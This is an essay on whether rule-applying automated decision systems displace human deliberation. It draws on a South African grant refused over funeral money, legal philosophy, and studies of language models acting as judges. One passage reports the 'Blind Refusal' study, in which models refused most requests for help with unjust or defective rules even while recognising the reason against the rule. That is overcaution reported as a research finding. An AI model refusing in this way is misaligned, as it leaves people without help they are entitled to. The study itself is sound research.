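# Can Explicit Rules Be Automated Without Displacing Human Deliberation?

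## Rules, discretion and automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. Government agencies use such systems to work out who qualifies for a benefit, and employers use them to reject applicants who lack a minimum qualification. Some systems handle a case from application to outcome without human involvement. Others produce an assessment that an employee then acts on, as when a bank clerk grants or refuses a loan after looking at a computed credit rating. In practice, full and partial automation can be hard to tell apart. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the field has no agreed definition. It also quotes a warning that people who lack the time, context or skills to judge a case will often "rubber stamp" what the software has prepared. The definition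 used here includes such decisions because the software largely determines them.

Automated systems for hiring, lending and admissions usually take over decisions that bureaucracies already made with written criteria and fixed roles, rather than decisions one person made freely. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* traces those arrangements in part to distrust of individual judgment, which can be subjective and inconsistent. Bureaucracies also built in protections, such as a duty to give reasons and a chance to correct mistakes. The dispute over automation is largely about whether those protections survive when a machine applies the criteria.

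### Written rules and learned scores

In the older kind of automated system, people write a rule and programmers translate it into code, as with software that checks benefit claims against an existing policy. These systems do not use machine learning, but many complaints about "algorithms" are about them.

In the other kind, a computer searches past records for patterns and uses them to score each new applicant. The textbook chapter gives the example of a college that trains a model on former students' records to predict the grades an applicant would earn, then admits the highest scorers. A model can also learn to imitate human decisions, as when an essay-marking program learns from the marks teachers gave earlier essays.

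A score affects an applicant only when somebody attaches a consequence to it, and "refuse every applicant who scores below 600" is as explicit a rule as "refuse every applicant who earns more than a set amount". The college's policy is also a rule, in which the number of places determines the cut-off. Rules based on scores and rules based on income differ in how much of the rule a person chose. Whoever sets an income limit chooses both the relevant fact and the amount. The designers of a scoring system choose the outcome to predict, the data and the cut-off, but the weight of each factor comes mostly from the statistics. A refused applicant may therefore know her score and the cut-off but not which of her circumstances counted against her.

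Both kinds can misjudge a person when they leave out relevant facts about that person. An insurer that charges more for red sports cars because their owners have had more accidents will also charge an exceptionally skilled driver more if it has no data on skill.

### The basic terms

A rule, such as "nobody with an income above 624 South African rand a month qualifies", attaches a fixed consequence to facts specified in advance. A standard, such as "a person in need of temporary assistance", requires evaluation in each case, since two careful officials can agree on every fact about an applicant and still differ on whether she is in need. One legal text can contain both, and these examples paraphrase regulations that Judge Leonard Twala (2025) reproduces in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Applying the rule can also involve doubt, because it is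 not always clear what counts as "income". Legal philosophers call this feature of general terms open texture.

Discretion is an official's legal power to choose among permissible outcomes. A caseworker has it if she may give a homeless household a place in transitional housing when the default is an emergency shelter. Deliberation is the act of weighing the reasons for and against an outcome, including whether the rule should govern the case, before deciding. The caseworker deliberates if she asks why the household keeps losing its housing and whether a shelter would help. If she accepts every default, she has discretion but does not deliberate. Deliberation is also possible without discretion, since a clerk may see that a rule produces a bad result but have no power to depart from it.

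A person is answerable for a decision when she can be asked for the reasons behind it and must give them as her own. A loan officer who turns a customer down and then has to explain why to the customer is answerable. Software engineers work with a different idea. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, describe a core problem of their field as getting a system to produce and preserve evidence that it behaved properly. They add that one must ask to whom the system is accountable and for what. Such evidence is valuable, and human officials often leave less of it. But a log that proves a program added up figures correctly does not provide a person who will defend the decision to add up those figures.

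### A refusal over funeral money

Suppose an agency pays a monthly grant to people who cannot support themselves, but refuses anyone whose bank deposits in a month exceed a threshold. It refuses an unemployed woman because her relatives have just paid money into her account for a family funeral, which put her deposits over the threshold. That money has been spent on the burial, and she has nothing to live on.

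The case is a simplified version of reports about a real programme, South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant. Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026) reports that Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother who had received the grant since March 2021, lost it in January 2023 after a bank check found additional income. She testified to the High Court that the only money had been R1,000 towards her mother's burial. Brenton van Vrede, an executive at the grants agency, told investigators that the agency sends the banks a file, and the banks add up whatever came into each account and report anyone who received more than R624.

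In the Daily Maverick, Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa describe a similar funeral collection. Their legal centre represented a friend of the court in the litigation. They note that a deposit might equally be a loan, a transfer within a household or money held for someone without an account. About 8 million people receive the grant, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal has yet to rule on the government's appeal against a judgment that struck down several of the regulations.

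The simplified case leaves out a good deal, including the government databases that the real agency also consults. It also assumes that the deposits are real, the sum is correct and the code works as intended, so an audit for software errors would find none. The problem is that the rule does not fit the case. The threshold exists to identify people who can support themselves, and money that goes straight to an undertaker does not help the claimant do that. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions two grounds for letting a human override a rule or an algorithm: errors in the data and unusual facts about the case. Better data would fix the errors, but it would help this claimant only if somebody had already decided that the purpose of a deposit matters.

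### Three places for deliberation

People can weigh reasons when they make a rule, when they decide a case under it, or when a claimant challenges the decision. An agency that promises to "keep a human role" may mean any of these, and the promise's value to a claimant depends on which one the agency means.

When officials make the rule, they can ask whether deposits are good evidence of means, where the threshold should lie, and whether to exempt money for funerals. A single discussion then governs millions of cases. South Africa's National Treasury argued in court that the bank check, which some called a blunt instrument, was necessary to keep ineligible people out of a very large programme. Even someone who rejects that argument can see that the Treasury was weighing the check's drawbacks against its benefits. But officials making the rule have not met the claimant, so someone has to anticipate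 her problem. The exemption also has to be one that the software can apply, and a bank total doesn't show that part of the money is for a funeral.

Automation can improve deliberation. The textbook chapter reports research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents. The authorities rarely made their reasons explicit, and outsiders could hardly reconstruct them afterwards. To build a learned score, the authorities would have had to name the outcome they wanted to predict. But every goal would then have to fit into that one target, which is awkward for a policy meant to help both the needy and the deserving.

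In deliberation at the moment of decision, by contrast, a caseworker sees the claimant's file before the refusal goes out, asks about the deposit, hears about the funeral, and considers whether the threshold should apply. She needs the relevant fact, the authority to depart from the rule and enough time to use both. Putting a person into the process does not guarantee any of them. The chapter also describes an American system for allocating home care in which an assessor visited a patient and had to complete a field about foot problems. The assessor recorded none, because the patient was an amputee. The assessor could see the amputation, but the form had no place to record it.

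The remaining opportunity for human judgment comes after the refusal, when the claimant can complain or appeal to a reviewer or tribunal that can look at the case afresh. This helps only claimants who know they can appeal and manage to do so, and they may have no money while they wait. Its value also depends on what the tribunal may hear. The South African regulations provided for a tribunal of human members but barred appellants from submitting information they had not given with the original application. On Twala's account, the online form also had no room for additional information, so a claimant could reach the tribunal but had no way to tell it about the funeral.

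*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners in the case put the rejection rate on appeal at 99%. A high rate does not by itself distinguish wrongful refusals from appeals with no merit, but a tribunal would also struggle to tell them apart when new evidence is excluded. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

Complaints outside the appeal process had a similar gap. Van Vrede told the investigators that in the early period the call centre passed disputed bank results to the agency's IT staff, who asked the bank's IT staff whether the program had made a mistake. In the funeral claimant's case, they would have found no mistake. An agency could truthfully report that officials debated the rule, an employee approved the refusal and a tribunal dismissed the appeal, even if nobody had ever considered whether money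 for a burial is income. The test in UK law is narrower and concerns only whether the decision itself had "meaningful human involvement".

### The question and its price

The first question is whether a system can apply explicit rules at scale while someone still considers whether the rule fits the case. The second is whether that review is worth its cost. They need separate answers because a form of review could be effective or affordable without being both.

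In March 2023, according to the figures in Twala's judgment, 14 million people applied for the grant and the agency approved 8.3 million. If officials spent ten minutes considering each application, they would need about 2.3 million hours, a full month's work for more than 14,000 people. Considering only the 5.7 million applications that the agency did not approve would still take about 950,000 hours. The agency repeats its means test every month. Any workable scheme therefore needs some rule for choosing which cases a person considers.

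Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat this as a problem of rationing. In their model two households compete in each period for one place. The default gives it to the more vulnerable household, and a caseworker may override the default when the other would benefit more. She has a limited number of overrides, so each one she uses is unavailable later. If V(τ, k) is the best total welfare she can expect with τ periods and k overrides left, she should override only when the gain is at least

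V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is the value of keeping the override for later. Take two periods and a single override. If there is an even chance that the last period will bring a case worth overriding, with an average gain of 10, the override is worth 5 if she saves it, and she should let any smaller gain pass today. She should be more patient still where most gains are modest and a few are enormous. Transferred to the grant, the lesson is uncomfortable: a reviewer with limited time may be right to leave some ill-fitting refusals alone.

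Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it opened up, and they departed from the baseline most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The researchers warn that staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. Whatever the cause, rules are supposed to prevent a family's chances from varying with the day of the week. Twala, who condemned the automated bank check, also objected to giving officials unfettered discretion when the bank's information and the government databases conflicted.

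Defenders of rules can also ask how much human enforcers deliberated in the first place. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of automated ball and strike calls, notes that legal scholars were already asking in the 2000s whether "perfect enforcement" of rules by technology is desirable. Their worry is strongest if human enforcers adjust the rule to the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* treats this as a question to test, asking whether judges already follow rule-like approaches when the law gives them discretion. Where they do, a coded rule may displace habit more often than thought, and the loss will be concentrated in the unusual cases in which a judge would have stopped to think.

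## Why a rule cannot settle every case it covers

Philosophers since Aristotle have argued that better drafting cannot prevent every case like the funeral refusal, because applying a rule takes something that the rule does not supply. They mean different things by this, and the differences matter for what a machine could do.

### Equity, judgment and practice

In book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right every time. The legislator therefore provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes go wrong. In an unusual case, the right course is to decide as the legislator would have done if he had been present and had known the facts. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of the stone. He gives an example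 in the *Rhetoric*. The law punishes wounding with iron, and a man wearing a ring strikes somebody. He is guilty under the written law, but Aristotle holds that in truth he is not, and that equity consists in recognising this.

Aristotle's test is harder to use than it looks, because his imagined legislator's answer can depend on how the question is put. The officials who set the grant threshold would probably have paid one bereaved woman if asked about her case. But if asked whether the agency should hear every claimant who wants to explain a deposit, they might have said no, since the Treasury defended the bank check as necessary in so large a programme.

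Kant's argument covers ordinary cases as well as unusual ones. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he separates the understanding, which grasps rules, from judgment, which tells whether something falls under a rule. An official deciding whether a payment counts as income might want a further rule, such as "treat a payment as income if it has feature F". She must then tell whether this payment has feature F, and a rule for that would raise the same difficulty again. The regress ends only when she recognises a case without consulting another rule. Kant concludes that practice and examples can sharpen judgment but no set of instructions can replace it. He says a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

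Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who has learned to write the series "add 2". The pupil continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. The teacher cannot refute him by pointing to the earlier examples, because they also fit the instruction "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000". Any explanation of the rule can also be read in an unintended way. Wittgenstein concludes that rules still have meaning because there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp in what they do after training in a common practice.

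This makes Wittgenstein hard to cite in support of the view that following a rule always takes deliberation. He says he follows rules blindly, and most clerks handle most files the same way. On his account, handling an ordinary case takes training. Deliberation becomes necessary when the common practice gives no answer, or gives one that its participants cannot accept.

### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the problem into modern legal theory in a 1958 article, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases, where a judge cannot deduce the answer and has to choose. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature open texture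 and traced it to two limits on legislators: they cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not settled their aims for the cases they did not foresee. For example, legislators who did not think of electric toy cars have not decided whether quiet in the park matters more than a child's fun.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same year that a rule's purpose matters even when its words seem plain. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. He also imagined a rule making it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, has dozed off sitting upright. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Read literally, the rule applies to the first man but not the second.

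A rule can fail in two ways. Its words may leave a case unsettled, which is Hart's problem. Fuller's truck is an example, because people can argue about whether a monument is still a "vehicle". A rule's words may also settle a case but produce a result that defeats the rule's purpose, which is the problem Aristotle saw in the man with the ring. Fuller's passenger is an example of this second failure, because he is certainly asleep and so the rule clearly covers him.

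The funeral refusal is the same kind of case as the sleeping passenger. The threshold refers to bank deposits, the relatives' payment was a bank deposit, and the total was over the limit. No dictionary or precedent on the meaning of "deposit" would help the claimant. The underlying South African regulations refer to income, and a lawyer could argue at length over whether burial money is income. The agency removed that doubt by counting deposits instead, which ensured that the burial money would count. Drafters who want a rule that nobody can dispute tend to choose facts that are easy to count, and those facts often match the rule's purpose less well. The bank total also misses a claimant who earns a decent living in cash.

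A defender of rules can accept all this. Frederick Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule works by fixing the result in cases where its purpose, taken alone, would support a different one. An official who departs from the threshold whenever it fits badly is in effect applying the purpose directly, and the agency loses the predictability it wanted. A bad fit therefore gives an official a reason to ask whether the rule should govern, but it does not show that she should be free to decide that it shouldn't.

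In the introduction to *Research Study on Text-Driven Law* (Diver, Duarte and colleagues, 2023), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that a court's task is to sustain the tension between general rules and single cases, and that it fails if it applies rules rigidly or decides each case arbitrarily. She also sees open texture as a protection, because people can challenge an official's reading of ambiguous words. That protection helps the funeral claimant less, because the word at issue is hardly ambiguous.

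### Three exceptions for a funeral

In Buhle Sibya's case, the threshold was R624 and the payment towards a burial was R1,000. If burial money is the problem, the agency can exempt it.

The agency first tells the banks to ignore any deposit whose payment reference contains "funeral" or "burial". The claimant now qualifies if her relatives typed one of those words. A man who earns R4,000 a month washing an undertaker's cars also qualifies, because his wages arrive under the name of a funeral parlour. The agency still refuses a woman whose cousin typed "for Mama" or left the field blank. Once people learn of the rule, some employers will also label wages as funeral money.

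So the agency ignores the labels and subtracts from each month's deposits whatever the claimant paid to a registered undertaker that month. The claimant's total falls from R1,000 to nothing, and the car washer is back over the threshold. But a teacher who earns R15,000 and spends it all on her father's funeral now has a counted income of zero, although she has a salary to support her. The exception also does not help a family that pays a carpenter for the coffin and a neighbour for the use of his truck, or one that pays the undertaker a few days into the next month. It does not cover other deposits that are not income either, such as a loan or money held for somebody else.

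The agency's third attempt at a rule ignores any deposit that leaves the account in full within seven days, whatever it was for. This exempts most burial money and most money held for other people, but also the wages of anyone who withdraws them in full on payday. If the agency stops counting cash withdrawals as money passed on, the rule no longer exempts families who pay for burials in cash, but it still exempts a worker whose whole wage goes straight to the landlord. A family that waits ten days for relatives to travel misses the deadline. A woman who borrows R1,000 and spends it slowly on food is still over the threshold, even though she has to repay the money.

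It is easy to find wording that sorts these people better, such as "ignore money that is not available for the claimant's own support". This would count the worker's rent money, which was available to support him, and ignore the money held for a neighbour. Whether it would count the loan is arguable. But this wording is a standard, so applying it requires the judgment that the threshold was meant to avoid.

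Exceptions can still be worth adding. If most of the bad refusals involve undertakers, the second exception would prevent many of them with little downside, and Hart himself held that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule. But the exercise gives reason to doubt that the list can ever be finished. Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie are more hopeful in *The Legal Singularity* (2023), where they foresee a "functionally complete" legal order with an immediate and just answer to practically any legal question. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, replies that discretion would remain but move into the choice of data, the thresholds and the handling of exceptions. The seven-day limit is a small example, because whoever chose seven days over ten decided the case of the family waiting for relatives. Markou also claims that the resulting order would no longer be law. That claim depends on a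 particular sociological theory of what law is, which his point about discretion does not require.

Aidid and Alarie offer evidence that computation can handle such cases. By Markou's account, their models predict outcomes under one doctrine of American tax law with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Markou objects that prediction from past decisions cannot capture how courts extend old categories to new facts. The grant shows a simpler difficulty. A model trained on the agency's past decisions could predict very accurately that the agency would refuse the funeral claimant, without being any help to her.

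### Language models and vague standards

This argument applies to software that compares recorded facts with fixed conditions. A language model can instead take the standard and a claimant's letter about the funeral, and return a decision with reasons. Kant's regress does not rule this out, since he and Wittgenstein both trace the ability that rules leave out to examples and training, and developers train language models on an enormous number of examples. Whether such a model exercises judgment is disputed, but its performance can be tested.

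Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied how people and language models apply rules whose text and purpose can conflict, such as a ban on vehicles in a park. In another scenario, a restaurant bans dogs so that pets will not disturb the customers. A blind man's guide dog violates the text of the rule but not its purpose, while a badly behaved pet monkey violates only the purpose. The researchers presented such cases to 115 lay people and to 240 separate runs of each of four models, and asked whether the person in the story broke the rule. Text and purpose both affected the answers of the people and of every model. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also wrote new stories after the models' training data ended. The human participants gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones, which nobody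 had predicted, and all four models shifted in the same direction.

Later experiments brought the number of models to 13, and extra computation for reasoning made no detectable difference to most of the models that allowed it. This result fits Wittgenstein's account of rule-following as a trained practice better than it fits the idea that separating a rule's text from its purpose requires long reflection. An important limit of the study is that participants did not have to decide what to do, and someone who agrees that the guide dog broke the rule can still hold the door open for it.

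Results are more mixed on questions like Hart's. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that models agree with people to some degree but can still give an implausible answer when they must say yes or no. Judges have begun to consult them anyway. An American appellate judge asked a model whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and found the answer helpful, although the point did not decide the case.

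### The same cases for models and judges

Lay people's intuitions are a modest benchmark for a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken. The experiment, which Spamann and Klöhn (2016) designed for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which made four versions with about eight judges each.

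The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. GPT-4o was strongly affected by the precedent but not by sympathy, as law students had been. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges and failed.

The follow-up used a car accident case from a second experiment, which Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges and reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the claim. The researchers varied the state where the court sat, the state where the accident happened, and which party attracted sympathy. The court's state determined whether a judge had to apply a fixed rule or an open-ended standard. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges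 or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did, and they found no effect of sympathy.

Eric Posner described the models' results in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the models applied the governing law with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The models followed formal law more strictly than the judges did in both experiments, but Posner is unsure whether this counts in their favor. He pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked his audience whether they would want students as judges.

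The meaning of "without a mistake" depends on whether a fixed rule or a standard applies. A departure from the expected answer is an error under a fixed rule, but it may be a permissible use of discretion under a standard. A scoring key with one right answer per version cannot distinguish an error from a permissible use of that discretion.

Neither experiment tests a case like the funeral, where the rule leaves out a fact that bears directly on what the threshold was meant to measure. A defendant's likeable character was legally irrelevant to the appeal, so a decision-maker who ignored it was not failing at equity in Aristotle's sense. We cannot infer from a model's strictness about irrelevant facts how it would treat a relevant fact that the rule omits.

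*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question by using real criminal cases. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment and two defective ones: a rigid version that applies the statute regardless of circumstances, and a version that argues from grounds with no legal support. The researchers then checked which of the three was closest to a model's own outcome. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 120 of 128 test cases, and seven of its eight misses were on the rigid side. Four commercial models together missed 53 times, and 39 of those misses were rigid. Three models that anyone can download mostly erred towards unsupported grounds.

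These results weaken any claim that models can only recite the statute. They also suggest that the better models tend to err in the direction that would hurt the funeral claimant. But the numbers are small, and one commercial model's misses split almost evenly, seven to five. The benchmark also treats every court decision as correct, an assumption that the two experiments with federal judges give reason to doubt.

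A model may recognise the reason against a rule without acting on it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with 1,290 requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception, along with some sound rules for comparison. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests that involved a defective rule or a justified exception. They discussed the reason against the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, but often still did not help. The parallel with a grant decision is loose, because a chatbot asked by a stranger for help in evading a rule has grounds for caution that an appeal reviewer lacks. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a thoughtful paragraph about the burial as a sign that the decision took the burial into account.

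One obstacle to AI judges listed in Posner's lecture is that a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its decision. Human judges have the same problem. In the war crimes experiment, judges wrote opinions about precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character, which had been the deciding factor.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's views of what is reasonable and found that the models' answers often varied less, even where their typical answer was within the human range. Asked how much notice a landlord should give, most models answered 24 hours. If a model decided individual cases that uniformly, it would turn "reasonable notice" into a 24-hour rule that nobody had enacted, and a tenant with unusual circumstances would be in the same position as the funeral claimant. Uniformity may appeal to anyone worried about arbitrary officials,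 but using models does not guarantee it. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), models translated ten EU provisions into formal terms, and the nine resulting versions diverged, sometimes where legal commentators also disagree.

Other researchers doubt that the models are good enough at law. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that models that sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but less than 40 per cent for legal reasoning. One examiner commented that an answer looked legitimate until you read it carefully. These are serious findings about the models of the time, but an argument for human judges that rests on them weakens as models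 improve.

The quality of the file is a more durable limit. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) observe that experiments simplify the information real judges face, and that a judge may notice things no data field records, such as remorse. In the experiments above, somebody had already assembled the relevant facts. The South African claimant had no place on the form to mention the burial, so a language model reading her application would have had as little information about it as the bank did.

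### Who should interpret

Kant's regress, Hart's park and the failed exceptions all support the conclusion that rules need interpretation. Someone or something has to recognise that a case falls under the rule and notice when the result defeats the rule's purpose. These arguments involve humans only because no other interpreter was being considered. The experiments do not show that a model should take over this work, but they make it risky to defend the human role by saying that only people can apply a standard.

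Posner still prefers a human judge, especially when the arguments on each side are evenly balanced. He would rather have a person "flip the coin" in those cases, because people can then argue with the result. A judge's coin flip is no more accurate than a machine's, so if Posner is right, the reason has to do with what the losing party can ask of the person who decided.

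## Why it may matter that a person decides

Posner's preference for a human coin flip could make sense even if machines erred less often than people. Several philosophers and lawyers have tried to explain why, and they share the idea that someone who loses a case can fairly complain about who or what decided it. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida offers the most demanding version of this idea.

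### The ordeal of the undecidable

Derrida (1990), in *Force of Law*, starts from the idea that we call a decision just or unjust only if the person who made it was free and responsible. But a just decision must also follow a rule, or it would be capricious. If a judge merely applies the rule, her decision may be legal, but she has acted as a calculating machine, and if she sets all rules aside and improvises, her decision isn't just either. Derrida asks her to follow the law while approving it afresh in each case, as if she had invented it herself. An official who refused the funeral claimant on these terms would have to see that the threshold covers the woman's case and also decide that it ought to govern it.

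The rule does not settle whether she should. Derrida calls this difficulty "the ordeal of the undecidable" and holds that a decision made without it only carries out a calculation. More information would not remove the difficulty, because at some point she has to stop deliberating and act. Derrida quotes Kierkegaard's remark that the instant of decision is a madness.

Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, applies this account to machine learning in *Cloud Ethics* (2020). The commentary *For cloud ethics* explains that she treats undecidability as a condition of every decision, including those that people and algorithms make together. She objects to algorithms because they hide this undecidability. In *Doubtful Algorithms*, Amoore describes how the designers of a border-control system adjusted the weights in a neural network and compared its risk scores with a target.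 A small change in the weights could alter the decision about a traveller. But the network outputs only a single number between 0 and 1, which does not show the designers' doubts.

Amoore's main example is NASA's estimate of the risk of losing a space shuttle, which involved no neural network. NASA had put that risk at 1 in 100,000 per mission before Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, asked the engineers for their own estimates. On Amoore's account, those who worked on the seals put the chance of failure at 1 in 25, and those who worked on the orbiter's engines put it at 1 in 200. She thinks Feynman wanted to show that nobody could calculate the risk. But the engineers' figures were also better calculations than NASA's, since NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.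 To that extent, the case for doubt is a case for accuracy, and a system that reported its uncertainty accurately would largely address it.

Neither Derrida nor Amoore sets the argument out in steps. Applied to automated decisions about people, it might run as follows.

1. A person is accountable for a decision only if it was her own free choice.
2. Someone who merely applies a rule to recorded facts makes no free choice about the result.
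3. In a hard case, the rules do not settle whether they should govern, so a person who faces that question has to choose without a calculation to rely on.
4. She makes the decision her own only by struggling through that choice.
5. When an automated system applies a rule to a hard case, nobody struggles over the case.
6. So nobody is accountable for the decision in that case.

The main problem is the premise that struggle makes a decision one's own. Suppose an official refuses the funeral claimant without a thought because she wants to leave early. She is plainly accountable, and the claimant will blame her for not struggling. Suppose another official lies awake over the file, then refuses and cannot say why. Her struggle does nothing for the claimant. Struggle seems neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and nobody can check for it. Derrida himself asks who could ever assure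 us that a decision took place, and that the judge did not follow some hidden calculation. An agency that required its officials to struggle would soon be relying on them to certify that they had.

This might not trouble Derrida or Amoore, because neither sets out to defend an accountable individual. Derrida finds the legal vocabulary of conscience and intention crude. Amoore calls the "human in the loop", the person supposedly supervising an automated system, an impossible figure, since no one person can engage with all the doubts within the system. In a recorded conversation, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, she adds that people and machines are hard to separate. Surgeons she interviewed said "we" to mean the team and the robot. A system that scores the risk of releasing a suspect draws on many thousands of earlier decisions about other people. Her work gives an agency a reason to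 keep its rejected alternatives visible and open to challenge, but it offers less to a claimant who wants to know whom to ask about a decision.

### Answering for a refusal

An argument from answerability need not rely on the struggle. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the legal philosopher Antony Duff treats responsibility as a relation in which a person answers for something, to somebody, in some role. An official who refuses a grant must answer to the claimant for the refusal because of the post she holds. If she has a good answer, she was responsible for the refusal but is not to blame for it.

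Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, describes how an organisation can keep excellent records of a decision that nobody answers for. In his example, a company uses software to help reject a job applicant. The data scientist can explain the model, the personnel department the choice of variables, the recruiter how she read the recommendation, and the compliance officer the checks, but nobody answers for the rejection itself. Heilbrunn calls the ability to reconstruct such a process auditability. Accountability, in his terms, requires someone who can justify the decision and take the consequences. He also claims that accountability shrinks as traceability grows. This is a conjecture, since his examples are invented and his paper is an unrefereed draft. A company that keeps logs can also name a manager who must defend each rejection.

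If a claimant tells an answerable official that the money went to the undertaker, the official must change the decision or say why the burial makes no difference. The reason given will also bind the official, to some degree, when the next bereaved claimant applies. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) contrasts this with an algorithmic system, which it makes no sense to try to convince. A person who wants a different result can only guess which inputs would produce it. That describes a threshold or a score very well, but it fits a language model less well, because a claimant can put an argument to the model and its output may change. Even then, the argument will help the next claimant only if the agency that runs the model commits to treating her the same way.

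People's stated reasons are often not what moved them, as the judges' opinions in the war crimes experiment showed. That would make those reasons useless if they served only to report what caused a decision. But an official who gives a reason also commits herself to defending it and applying it again, and others can hold her to that even if her real motive was irritation. She can make the same commitment about a result she did not produce. If software refuses a claim and an official then hears the objection, understands the grounds and stands by the refusal, the claimant has someone who answers for it. The official needs enough understanding to defend the result and enough power to change it, but the argument doesn't show that she must have made the original decision.

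### Changing places

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A juror who convicts a defendant lives under the same criminal law and could one day be tried under it. The defendant therefore faces an equal who would have to live with the same treatment. Software has no liberty to lose, so they think the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants. They want a defence of human judgment that will still hold as machines improve, because they concede that people can still catch some errors that machines miss but expect this advantage to fade.

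Unlike the argument from answerability, this argument applies to the initial decision. An official who only defends the software's result afterwards has not judged the case as someone who could be in the claimant's position. The main example is the jury, which fits the argument better than a grants office does. A salaried official is unlikely ever to need a grant for people with no means of support, and many judges will never face a robbery charge. If a remote possibility of being in the claimant's position is enough, the official and the claimant need have little in common beyond being human. If the decision-maker must run a real risk of needing the grant, most officials would not qualify, and the agency should recruit its reviewers from among former claimants, which would be a more radical reform than keeping a human in the process.

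Reciprocity could also come from lawmaking, since legislators who set a speed limit have to drive under it. But legislators almost never live under the income thresholds they set for the destitute, so this reciprocity tends to be weakest for the people who depend most on the rule.

### Arendt and judging with others

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* draws a different argument from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. She used "plurality" for the fact that people meet as equals who are each distinct, and "natality" for their capacity to begin something new. She thought judgment involves imagining how a particular matter looks from other people's positions. A person can do this alone, but does it better when the others are present and can object.

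Algorithmic systems differ on all three counts. They sort people into categories, project past patterns forward, and pursue a goal that somebody has already set. More data makes the categories finer but doesn't change any of this. The article gives the example of drug addiction treatment, where practitioners stopped seeing addiction as a purely medical problem and began to consider patients' social circumstances. It argues that no program could have started that shift, because people had to fight for a new idea of what the treatment was for.

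The algorithm that set school grades in Britain in 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams, shows the same limit in an explicit rule. As Amoore explains in the conversation published by the UNSW Centre for Ideas, it fitted pupils' grades to their school's past marks. A brilliant pupil at a school without a history of top marks could not get one. Classes too small for the calculation, which were common in private schools, got their teachers' grades instead. Amoore was struck that the protesting teenagers wanted the algorithm scrapped rather than made fairer.

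Arendt's ideas are a weaker case for leaving decisions to a lone caseworker than they first appear. The article concedes that officials with discretion may decide on irrelevant grounds, including private gain, and suggests that a diverse group discussing the matter face to face will often judge better. This supports juries, appeal panels and wider discussion when officials write a rule. Arendt also worried about officials long before they used computers. Heilbrunn applies her account of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whose trial she reported, to a manager who marks an employee as underperforming because a dashboard recommends it. The manager makes the decision and cites the indicators when challenged, but does not exercise the kind of judgment Arendt had in mind.

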